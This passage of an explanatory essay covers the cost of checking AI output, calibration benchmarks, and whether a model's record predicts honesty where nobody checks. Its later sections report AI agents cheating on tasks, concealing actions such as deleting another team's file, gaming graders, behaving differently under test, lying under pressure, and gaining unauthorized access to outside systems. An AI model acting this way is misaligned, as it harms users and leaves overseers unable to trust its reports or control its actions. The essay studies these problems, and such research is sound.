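cost to automate = complexity / (computing power × knowledge).

The cost of verifying the result depends on people:

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience.

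The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether the work was right, which may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment. Catalini and colleagues count the delay as a cost because whoever approves the work stays responsible for it until the outcome is known. Experience helps an expert foresee that outcome, but experienced experts also charge more. If a pharmacist with twice the experience of a colleague needs half the time and earns three times as much per hour, her checks cost 50 percent more.

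Doubling computing power halves the cost of having AI do a task but doesn't change the cost of having a person verify the result. Firms give a task to AI when that costs less than a worker's wage, and they can afford to verify the result when that costs less than the most they would pay for a check. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can affordably do minus the share that people can affordably verify. As computing gets cheaper, AI can affordably do more tasks, so the gap widens and competition pushes firms to use unverified output.

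Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it, so automating junior jobs leaves fewer future experts. They cite a study that found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Whenever the remaining experts correct an AI system, they produce training data that helps AI take over more of their work.

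These conclusions depend heavily on the model's assumptions. It treats unverified AI work as adding nothing useful to the economy, but an unchecked answer about two drugs is just as useful to the customer as a checked one if it is right. The gap itself can also mislead, because it compares two totals. If AI could do half of all tasks and people could afford to verify only the other half, the gap would be zero, although nobody could verify anything the AI did. (Catalini and colleagues measure that overlap separately.)

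The assumption most open to challenge is that checking will stay slow. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the research, *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), biology fixes the time a person needs to check AI's work. But the model in that research allows for better tools, possibly including AI, to reduce that time.

### Whether AI can do the checking

Catalini and colleagues consider this reply. If an AI checker is cheaper than a human one, its cost, which falls with the price of computing, replaces the human cost in the second formula, and far more tasks appear verifiable. But they warn that this improvement may be an illusion, because a checker that shares the first system's blind spots will approve its mistakes. Machine-checked proof avoids this problem because the program that checks the proof is not another AI model.

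Some evidence suggests that AI checkers are improving. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested up to 18 models on tasks such as deciding whether a summary is faithful to its source. Hsiao told each model that it had been overconfident in the past and asked it to argue for both answers before choosing one. On one set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 8.9 to 3.8 percentage points. These instructions made older models somewhat less accurate, but not newer ones. When a checker's stated confidence closely matches its accuracy, a person can use it to decide which verdicts to review. However, Hsiao could measure the improvement only because people had already labelled the examples.

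Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, doubts that better AI will solve the problem in science. A plausible paper used to take a long time to write, which helped journals by discouraging people with nothing to report. Even if the best AI systems became excellent scientists, anyone who wanted a longer list of publications could use a worse one. Ma adds that a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, while someone must still run a better checker on each paper separately. This second point seems weaker, because a journal could also run thousands of AI checks at once, though it would still need to know how many errors they missed.

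### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a check costs *c*, the answer is wrong with probability *e*, the check catches an error with probability *k*, and an uncaught error costs *L*. Accepting the answer unchecked has an expected cost of *eL*. Checking it costs *c* plus the errors that slip through, or *c* + *e*(1 − *k*)*L*. The second figure is smaller when

*c* < *e* × *k* × *L*.

A check is worthwhile when it costs less than the chance of an error, times the chance that the check catches it, times the loss the error would cause.

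If a check costs $20, catches 80 percent of errors and could prevent a $1,000 loss, the pharmacist should check a system that is right 95 percent of the time. The expected saving is 0.05 × 0.8 × $1,000, or $40. For a system that is right 99 percent of the time, the saving is only $8, so she should accept the answer. The two options cost the same at 97.5 percent. A larger loss changes the decision:

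| Chance that the answer is right | Expected saving from a check if an error costs $1,000 | If an error costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $80 | $800 |
| 95% | $40 | $400 |
| 99% | $8 | $80 |
| 99.9% | $0.80 | $8 |

So she might reasonably accept a system's answer about an adult's painkiller without checking it, but check the same system's answer about a newborn. The rule also assumes that she can assign a value to harm. If she can't, she could instead set a maximum acceptable risk and check whenever the risk of relying on an answer exceeds it.

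Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves an equivalent rule for documents that computers read, and notes that reviewers can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Suppose the pharmacist makes 1 percent of correct answers wrong, and each wrong answer costs $1,000. At 95 percent reliability, the expected saving per answer falls from $40 to $30.50, which still justifies the check. At 99 percent, her changes would prevent $8 of losses per answer and cause $9.90, so checking would add to losses even if it were free.

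The catch rate matters as much as the error rate. Participants in Park and colleagues' study reported omissions at a rate of only 39 percent. At 95 percent reliability, a check that caught errors at that rate would save $19.50, slightly less than it cost.

By the same arithmetic, a ten-cent AI check is worth running on the 99 percent system even if it catches only one error in twenty, because it saves 50 cents on average. But the check becomes dangerous when people trust its approval too much. Suppose the pharmacist's system is right 95 percent of the time, and she believes that an AI checker approves every right answer and catches 80 percent of the wrong ones. Once the checker approves an answer, she will estimate the chance of an error at about 1 percent and skip her own $20 check. If the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the system and catches only 20 percent of the wrong answers,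 the chance of an error is about 4 percent, and her own check would have saved about $32 on average.

The rule requires an estimate of how often the system is wrong, so even someone who decides claim by claim whether to check has to vet the source first, which takes a lot of evidence. By a formula that Lonkar gives, the pharmacist would need 119 test answers without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 2.5 percent, her break-even point. A system that was right 99 percent of the time would usually make at least one mistake in a test that long, so she would probably need a longer one. Showing that the error rate was below one in a thousand would take about 2,995 faultless answers. These figures assume independent cases, and she would learn much less from 119 questions about the same few drugs.

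Each check also adds to the record of the system's accuracy, a benefit the rule leaves out. A pharmacist who stopped checking because her system had reached 99 percent accuracy would not notice if an update reduced it to 90. She should keep checking a few answers at random, even if each check isn't worth making for that answer alone.

### Checking only the doubtful answers

A single error rate treats all answers alike. In selective review, people accept the answers in which the system states high confidence and inspect the rest. Suppose the pharmacist's system gives 100 answers, of which she expects 95 to be right. It is more confident in 80 of them, which are right 99 percent of the time, and less confident in the other 20, which are right 79 percent of the time. With the same costs as before, her choices look like this:

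| What she checks | Cost of checks | Expected loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| All 100 answers | $2,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| The 20 doubtful answers | $400 | $1,640 | $2,040 |
| 20 answers, if confidence is unrelated to accuracy | $400 | $4,200 | $4,600 |

Checking only the answers the system is unsure of works best if its confidence separates good answers from bad ones. If it doesn't, the user does much worse than if she had checked everything.

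If the pharmacist has time for exactly 20 checks, she needs only discrimination. She also needs calibration when she has to decide how many answers are worth checking. If a system claimed 98 percent confidence but was right 90 percent of the time, she would skip a check worth $80.

Lonkar recommends choosing the cut-off on one set of cases and testing it on another, because a cut-off chosen after seeing the errors will look better than it is. If no cut-off keeps errors within the limit without giving reviewers more cases than they can handle, the system should not run unsupervised, and people should not relax the limit to make it pass.

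*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that when reviewers are short of time, they should choose which answers to check by how likely each is to be wrong and also by whether they could fix the error, how much harm it would do and how long the review would take. A pharmacist could reasonably check a more reliable-looking answer about a blood thinner before a doubtful one about vitamin tablets. This follows from the check-or-trust rule, but the experimental support is thin. When reviewers could check 20 percent of answers, ranking by risk alone did almost as well as the fuller ranking on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. The fuller ranking did better on another measure, but that measure relied on assumptions about which kinds of error reviewers can fix.

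Selective review is weakest against errors that a system makes confidently. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared ways of choosing answers to financial questions for review. When reviewers could see a fifth of the answers, picking them at random would have caught about 20 percent of the confident errors, while methods that used only the models' outputs caught between 7 and 25 percent. Probes, which are small programs trained to predict errors from a model's internal calculations, caught between 26 and 40 percent. They still missed most of the confident errors, and customers usually cannot use them on commercial models because they cannot see the internal calculations.

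### How much review one set of tools needed

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tried to measure how much output people would still have to review in a regulated financial firm. The tasks were extracting details from fund documents, screening names against a list, reconciling account balances, classifying clients under a European regulation, summarizing long filings and comparing several documents. Ahuja ran four AI models on all six tasks in three ways:

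- The plain version simply did the task.
- The second version also quoted a source passage and stated its confidence for each item, and declined to answer if the document did not support one.
- The third version did all this and then reread its own work against the source and corrected it.

That made 72 configurations. Ahuja ran each one three times and scored 5,093 items in total. Fifty-seven configurations passed a "demonstration" test by getting everything right in one run on one case. Only 32 met a stricter standard for real use, which required 99 percent accuracy, the same answer each time, genuine quotations and confidence that separated right answers from wrong ones. Of the 25 that passed only the demonstration, 22 had accuracy problems, and the other three failed only because they gave different answers to the same question.

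Ahuja used half the cases to choose a confidence cut-off intended to leave errors in no more than 1 percent of items, then applied it to the other half to estimate how much work would remain for reviewers.

| Version | Share of output to review | Configurations within the error limit | Accuracy | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 96.2% | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 94.8% | 11.9 seconds |
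| Citations, confidence and self-checking | 44% | 16 of 20 | 94.8% | 22.1 seconds |

The second version halved the review work, but in three of 20 configurations the missed errors exceeded the limit. Self-checking took almost twice as long again and reduced review by only another five percentage points. It did not detectably improve accuracy, as one would expect if a model that misses its own mistake once tends to miss it again. The 44 percent figure may also be too low. Ahuja calculated that a reviewer with perfect hindsight would have needed to inspect 47 percent of the self-checked output to stay within the limit, so some of the apparent reduction probably came from skipping items that needed review.

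The figure for the plain version is 100 percent because it states no confidence, which leaves no cut-off to choose, so Ahuja counts everything as needing review. A firm could instead vet the source by using the system's record on each task, which would save a good deal of review here even without stated confidence. The models extracted every detail from the fund documents correctly in all three versions, so a firm that had tested this thoroughly could reasonably leave much of that work unchecked. Reconciling balances would need more checking, because accuracy there was only about 80 percent.

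Selective review looked much less promising on real documents. The first four tasks used artificial documents, which were tidier than real ones but let Ahuja know the correct answers exactly. The last two used real filings, and no configuration met the stricter standard on either task. When the models summarized these filings, a correct item had higher stated confidence than an incorrect one only 52 percent of the time, and chance would give 50 percent. A reviewer who used that confidence to decide what to skip would do little better than one who skipped items at random.

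Ahuja worked alone and calls this a "first measurement" with a modest sample. Four models and three runs are too few to show whether self-checking is better or worse than citations alone, and 16 out of 20 is hardly different from 17. The standards for real use are one practitioner's judgment. Ahuja also found an error in the answer key that had marked correct answers from two models as wrong, and noticed it only because a result looked implausible. The exact percentages may well differ at another firm. The more useful finding is that a tool's review burden can differ greatly from its error rate, and that a firm can measure both before relying on the tool.

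### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Developers could help by publishing their models' calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy, but they seldom do. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, looked at technical reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports gave results on dozens of tests, but none included calibration. OpenAI had reported it for GPT-4, and found that training on human feedback made it worse. Part of the reason may be that most tests give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score.

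Independent researchers have filled some of the gap. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average the models were 88 percent confident and 79 percent accurate. They were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones, as people tend to be. In one test, the models guessed how long a person would live and stated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, they put the chance at 34.2 percent on average, but the true figure was 9.6 percent. Models marketed for step-by-step reasoning were better calibrated on this test, with an average error of 3.7 percentage points compared with 15.0 for the others.

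This pattern is bad for selective review because the models are most overconfident on the questions they most often get wrong. A pharmacy chain could use its own records to correct a system's confidence figures, for instance by treating "90 percent" as 80. But a correction based on common drug pairs could be badly wrong for rare ones.

Newer models do better, though unevenly. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been in the right place, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Someone who guessed among four options and always stated 25 percent confidence would score 0.1875.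 Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. The worst score was 0.367, from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, even though it was one of Google's newer models.

The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so the model with the best score isn't necessarily the best calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 was in fact underconfident on all four types of question. Underconfidence would lead a pharmacist to make some unnecessary checks, which is usually a less serious mistake than skipping necessary ones. The comparison between models and people is also limited because it includes only one volunteer.

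Models are still often wrong and poorly calibrated on much harder questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. In the first published results, models were right less than 10 percent of the time, with calibration errors above 80 points. By December 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard was right 54.8 percent of the time, with a calibration error of 39 points. The next two were almost equally accurate, at 46.5 and 46.4 percent, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51 points. A buyer who compared only accuracy would think these two were interchangeable, but the better-calibrated one is far more useful to somebody deciding what to check.

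A model can also show doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software, and scores each model by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 67, with 79 percent of answers right. That implies it answered about 12 percent of questions wrongly and did not fully answer about 9 percent, so when it did not know something, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did so only 4 percent of the time, the lowest rate of any model. A low rate alone does not make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate.

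### Making claims cheaper to check

If checking is the bottleneck, AI developers and their customers could design outputs to be easier to check. Lonkar proposes giving reviewers an "evidence packet" with each item a system extracts from a document. In Lonkar's example, a bank statement shows a payroll payment of 480,000 leaving an account, but the system records it as money coming in. The packet would contain an image of the entry, its position on the page, the exact text, the system's interpretation and a comparison with the running balance. The mismatch with the balance would show the reviewer that the system had read the number correctly but got the direction wrong. Lonkar has not tested whether packets save time, but they probably would, because much of a reviewer's work is finding the right place to look.

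Software can do part of the checking when a system quotes its sources. In Ahuja's tests on real filings, about 7 or 8 percent of the quoted passages did not appear in the documents they were attributed to. A simple text search can find these with almost no effort. A person still has to decide whether a genuine quotation supports the claim.

Ma would go further and have scientists publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that links each claim to the evidence, assumptions and definitions behind it. A paper turns a network of claims and evidence into a story, and without a blueprint, every reader who wants to check the paper has to reconstruct that network. The idea comes from mathematicians who split long proofs into short pieces so that many people can work on them with Lean. A blueprint takes expert effort to make, but the author makes it once and every checker benefits. If it took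 ten hours to make and saved each checker two, five checkers would together save as much time as the author had spent.

Ma has built only a prototype, and scientific claims rarely follow from their evidence as strictly as a theorem follows from its axioms. An author could draw an arrow in a blueprint from a weak trial to a strong conclusion. But the blueprint would at least make that arrow easy to find, so a pharmacist worried about one claim in a summary of forty trials could check that claim without reading all forty.

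Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every test of a model to report calibration alongside the main score. For multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics and code, testers usually already have the confidence figure and the judgment of correctness they need to do this. Long free-form answers are harder because one answer may contain dozens of claims of different quality, and there is no agreed way to score the whole.

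Catalini and colleagues point out that firms have a reason to spend too little on checking, because when one firm develops better checks, others benefit from its tools and its knowledge of what goes wrong. They want governments to treat collections of verified answers as a public good, and to make firms bear more of the cost of their systems' errors, which would lead them to spend more on checking.

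Cheaper checks would change which systems are worth checking. If linked evidence reduced the cost of the pharmacist's check from $20 to $5, she should check even a system that was right 99 percent of the time, because the expected saving from each check is $8. But if she began to look only at the passage the system had chosen, and caught 40 percent of errors instead of 80, the expected saving would fall to $4, which is less than the check costs.

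## Whether a good record predicts honesty where no one can check

A pharmacist can check her AI system's answers about common pairs of drugs, but not about a drug that came out last month. Even if the system has been right every time she checked, that record may not justify believing it when she can't check.

### What a clean record proves

If a system were wrong 1 percent of the time, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random checks would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5 percent. So after 300 checks without an error, the pharmacist can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. In general, the upper limit on the rate after *n* checks without an error is about 3/*n*. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checks without an error, or more than a year of full-time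 work at five minutes per check.

These figures assume that the checked answers are like the unchecked ones. Among answers she can check, the pharmacist can ensure this by choosing which to check at random after the system has replied. But her sample can't include questions that nobody can check. If those make up a tenth of her questions, the system could get all of them wrong and still have 300 clean checks on the rest.

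It would be very odd if such a system made mistakes only on hard questions. The more serious worry is that the methods developers use to train and test AI systems could make them less honest exactly where nobody is checking.

### Training that rewards looking right

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. If the grader makes mistakes, the model being trained can learn to exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four flawed training setups, and in each one models learned to exploit the flaw without being told to.

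Suppose a developer trains a model to summarize drug trials, and the grader checks whether a summary is clear and cites forty trials but never opens the trials. Training will favour summaries that look thorough, whether or not they are.

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to track how often finished models cheat. Its researchers give AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measure the share of runs in which the agent cheats. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes one agent that had to free up space on a shared system. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

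| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models cheat least, so a model evidently does not have to cheat to be capable. Developers can also reduce cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, compared with 14.1 percent for Claude Opus 5. But 25 scenarios are too few for precise estimates, and the plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan can also count only the cheating it recognizes.

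Undetected cheating makes a system's record look better than it is. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of 23 hacking puzzles and audited 1,518 transcripts of their attempts. The models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but solved only 26.1 percent of the puzzles without cheating. Anyone relying on the pass rate would have overestimated the models' skill by more than half. Under the strictest instructions not to cheat, the share of attempts with cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more.

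The pharmacist could ask the system whether it had cut corners, but it might not admit to doing so. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried asking models that had broken the rules of its hacking tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was not much more help, since it often did not mention the cheating.

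Retraining can also correct a model's behavior in some situations but not others. The Decoder reports that Anthropic used human feedback to retrain a model that had learned to cheat. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when programming. Someone who vetted it only by talking to it would have thought the retraining had worked.

### Models that recognize tests

A test is a poor guide to an AI system's everyday behaviour if the system can tell when it is being tested and acts differently then. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, reported in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognized when researchers were testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. But a system that recognizes a test may be just as honest when it isn't being tested.

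So the important question is whether a model's honesty depends on what it thinks the graders want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to measure this. They could have told the model in its instructions what the graders rewarded, but capable models are sometimes suspicious of such claims. Instead, they changed what it believed:

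1. They wrote two sets of invented documents, in the style of news articles, textbooks and academic papers. In one set, graders reward finishing the task at all costs, and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, these preferences are the other way round.
2. They trained one copy of the same model on each set.
3. They gave both copies a task that the model could finish only with a restricted tool, after promising a supervisor not to use it.
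4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

If the model kept its promises for their own sake, or because its developer wanted it to, the graders' preferences would not make it more likely to cheat. The two copies behaved fairly similarly for an early version of OpenAI's o3 model, but very differently for a version from late in training, which tended to follow the graders' preferences. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator, gave the same result.

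The method seems to measure what it is supposed to. When Højmark and colleagues used it on a question of programming style, the gap between copies averaged 33 points out of 100 for an ordinary model and 86 for a version that other researchers had trained to cheat.

These versions of o3 had received no safety training, and o3 is an old model, so the experiment doesn't show that today's products behave like this. It does show why a high score on an honesty test is ambiguous, since a model could earn it either by valuing honesty or by working out that the test rewards honesty. The two kinds of model would behave differently only when no grader seemed to be present, which is when the pharmacist most needs to know which kind she has.

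Tests can also miss misconduct because nobody thought to test the situation that leads to it. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misconduct this serious. They had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed evidence about whether it was real. Most people never ask an AI system to carry out a cyberattack, and Anthropic thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Still, Anthropic was misled by the models' record, even though it knew them better than any customer could.

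### Accurate but dishonest

A model is accurate when its beliefs match the facts, and honest when its statements match its beliefs. Most tests compare a model's statements with the facts, so they don't separate accuracy from honesty. A model could therefore score better by learning more, without becoming more honest.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure honesty separately from accuracy. They first ask a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then give it a reason to lie. If the second answer contradicts the first, they count it as a lie, whatever the truth is. Suppose two drugs interact, and a model says so when asked neutrally but tells customers they don't because the manufacturer has instructed it to promote them. The model is lying, even though its belief is accurate. A model that told customers the same thing because it believed it would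 be honest but wrong.

The benchmark has more than 1,500 examples in six categories, listed in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). Some examples prompt the model to invent statistics, and others test whether it will stand by a falsehood it has already told. In one category, private instructions give the model the facts and encourage it to tell the user something else.

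Using MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure, Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Leading models that did well on existing tests of truthfulness still often lied when pressured. These results are from early 2025, and newer models may do better. The pharmacist isn't pressing her system to lie, but a vendor with a stake in the answer could do so through instructions she can't see.

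The benchmark can miss lies too, because it treats a model's neutral answer as its belief. A model that told the same lie with and without pressure would pass. This matters less for catching lies told under pressure than for the pharmacist, who has no second answer to compare with the first.

AI agents also deceive people outside benchmarks. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the AI evaluation organization METR, includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. The company running the agent can do that monitoring, but a customer who sees only the final answer can't.

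### Making "I don't know" worthwhile

Developers can remove one incentive to mislead by changing how they score answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucination partly to the usual grading, which gives no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point, a model with probability *p* of being right averages *p* points by guessing and none by declining. Some of the influential tests the paper reviews also use AI judges that occasionally mark long wrong answers correct, which rewards bluffing even more.

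Their remedy is to deduct points for errors. Choose a confidence level *t*, such as 90 percent, below which the model should decline to answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, but a wrong answer now costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. Cancelling −*pt* from both sides leaves *p* > *t*, so answering benefits the model only when its confidence is above *t*.

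| Confidence required | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point | +0.6 |
| 75% | 3 points | +0.2 |
| 90% | 9 points | −1.0 |

If the graders tell the model the penalty beforehand, the same model can answer freely when little is at stake and hold back when an error would be dangerous, as in a pharmacy (the bottom row).

However, the penalty works only if the grader notices the errors. Suppose the penalty is nine points, but the grader catches only half of the wrong answers and marks the rest as right. The model then gains by answering whenever it is more than 80 percent sure, instead of the 90 percent it would need if the grader caught every error. If the grader catches one wrong answer in ten, guessing improves the model's expected score however unsure it is, just as it did without a penalty. Developers therefore need questions they can grade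 well to teach a model to admit ignorance, and they have to hope that the habit carries over to other questions.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) have the model state its confidence instead of choosing whether to answer. They reward it for being right and subtract the Brier score of its stated confidence. If the two parts have equal weight, a model with probability *p* of being right gets its highest expected reward, *p*², by stating *p*. Because *p*² increases with *p*, the reward doesn't favor a worse answer whose probability is easier to judge. Their training improved both accuracy and calibration. But this method also requires somebody to know which answers were right.

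### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to report their own misconduct. A model gives its answer as usual, then writes a confession listing what the instructions required, whether the answer complied, and anything it was unsure about. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting a violation raises the confession's score and doesn't affect the answer's score, so a model that cheated can keep its reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

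OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking in situations designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so it must have failed to report a larger share of its violations. Most of the failures to confess came from confusion, for instance when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

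One experiment used a grader that was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, regardless of its actual length, and the grader often accepted these labels. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, but these became more honest during training. By the end, they reported nearly every violation.

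Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth is usually easier than sustaining a lie. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader by cheating. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. When the model is later asked to confess, denying that it cheated might again have a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader. But if it shows exactly how it cheated, the grader can easily confirm this, so an honest confession has a higher expected reward than a denial.

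This reasoning is persuasive for cheating that leaves evidence, but less so for the pharmacist's summary of forty trials. If the model had skipped twelve, a grader who hadn't read the trials might find "I skipped twelve" no easier to confirm than "I read them all." Confessing would then have no clear advantage over denial.

OpenAI's tests also gave the model reasons to misbehave in its answer, but no obvious reason to lie in its confession. The training may have made the model more thorough in finding its faults without making it more honest. A better test would start with a model that lies in its confessions and see whether the training stops it. In follow-up tests, Barak and colleagues found that confessions generally became more explicit after training, but they seemed to get worse in a test where the model deliberately underperformed. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases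 in which the model admitted that it gave wrong answers but didn't say why.

Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might be honest only in answering the questions people thought to ask. A confession that the system had skipped some trials would still be useful to the pharmacist, because she would know where to look. She would learn much less from a report of no problems, especially if the model had never had to confess to this kind of mistake in training.

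### Evidence from inside the model

A confession is still something the model says, so researchers would like evidence of honesty that doesn't depend on its word. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave many copies of a model different behaviours that they had chosen and therefore knew. They then trained a single add-on, a small set of extra weights, that makes each copy state what it has learned, and trained it further to produce accurate reports rather than invented ones. The add-on also worked on models trained very differently, including some in which an attacker had disguised the training's purpose.

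This is a better test than simply asking a model about itself, because the researchers could check the answers. It is still uncertain how well the add-on would work on behaviour that emerged by accident and that nobody knew about, but *Introspective Coupling* offers some encouragement. Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of other, similar models, and the explanations often fitted the trained models' own behaviour better than that of the models they were meant to explain. This happened only when the two models' behaviour remained similar enough during training, so such explanations aren't automatically reliable.

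Interpretability research can avoid relying on what a model says. Ren and colleagues found that adjusting models' internal states could make them more honest on MASK. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity for signs that it was aware of being graded, and found them in about 5 percent of the training episodes sampled. Developers could use such a monitor to find cases where a model behaved well because it thought a grader was watching, even if it never wrote this down.

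The evidence is weaker when developers want to know what a model really believed. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation while it took harmful actions on the real internet. Anthropic first explained the incidents by saying the models had believed this. It later withdrew the explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had said.

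Anthropic's researchers changed their minds mainly because of behavioural experiments. They reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. If its belief in a simulation had been guiding its actions, weakening that belief should have changed them more. The researchers also showed individual pieces of evidence to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognize them as signs of a real system. Interpretability analyses only "weakly suggested" that the model's statements might not match its internal state.

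Interpretability can now provide evidence for or against believing a system, but that evidence isn't enough to settle the question. The pharmacist would also have to rely on the developer, or on outsiders with access to the model, to report it.

### Passing the buck to AI

How far a record can justify trust matters most to people who want AI systems to do safety research. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), Joshua Clymer considered how developers might let AI systems somewhat more capable than people take over the job of making future AI systems safe. The developers would then have to act on research they could not fully judge.

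Clymer would extend trust gradually. Developers would give AI agents most of their abilities by training them on tasks that are easy to check, then train them further on tasks that are hard to check. He would trust an agent with the larger job if it was not seriously faking good behaviour, looked highly competent and safe to the people who examined it, and was likely to remain so once it worked without them. He would pay particular attention to how it changed its mind. If an agent responded to new evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable people, he thought, its conclusions could end up about as good as those people would reach with much more time.

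Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies' safety plans, asked why people should trust an AI to report good safety arguments honestly if they can't tell good arguments from bad ones. He wanted a simple reason, not an elaborate diagram in which a mistake would be hard to spot. As an example, he imagined a funder that holds essay contests to find flaws in its views on AI risk, but whose judges always give the prize to someone who says the risk is even smaller than the funder thinks. An AI system trained on the judges' decisions would learn to reassure them.

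The two sides partly agree about training on easy tasks. Clymer agreed that training agents only to repeat people's present opinions about safety would be much worse than giving people more time to think. He relied on the agents learning how good researchers improve their opinions. But someone still has to judge whether an agent is reasoning well on questions where nobody knows the answer, and Yudkowsky's judges would make the same mistakes there.

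Yudkowsky's demand for simplicity is hard to meet, and people don't usually require it. Nobody could give a one-line reason for trusting a hospital, because that trust depends on training, records, colleagues and courts. But he has a point about long arguments, which can easily fail even when each step is very likely to be right. A hospital can also learn from its mistakes, whereas AI developers may not get a second attempt if the first system to take over safety research deceives them and shapes its successors.

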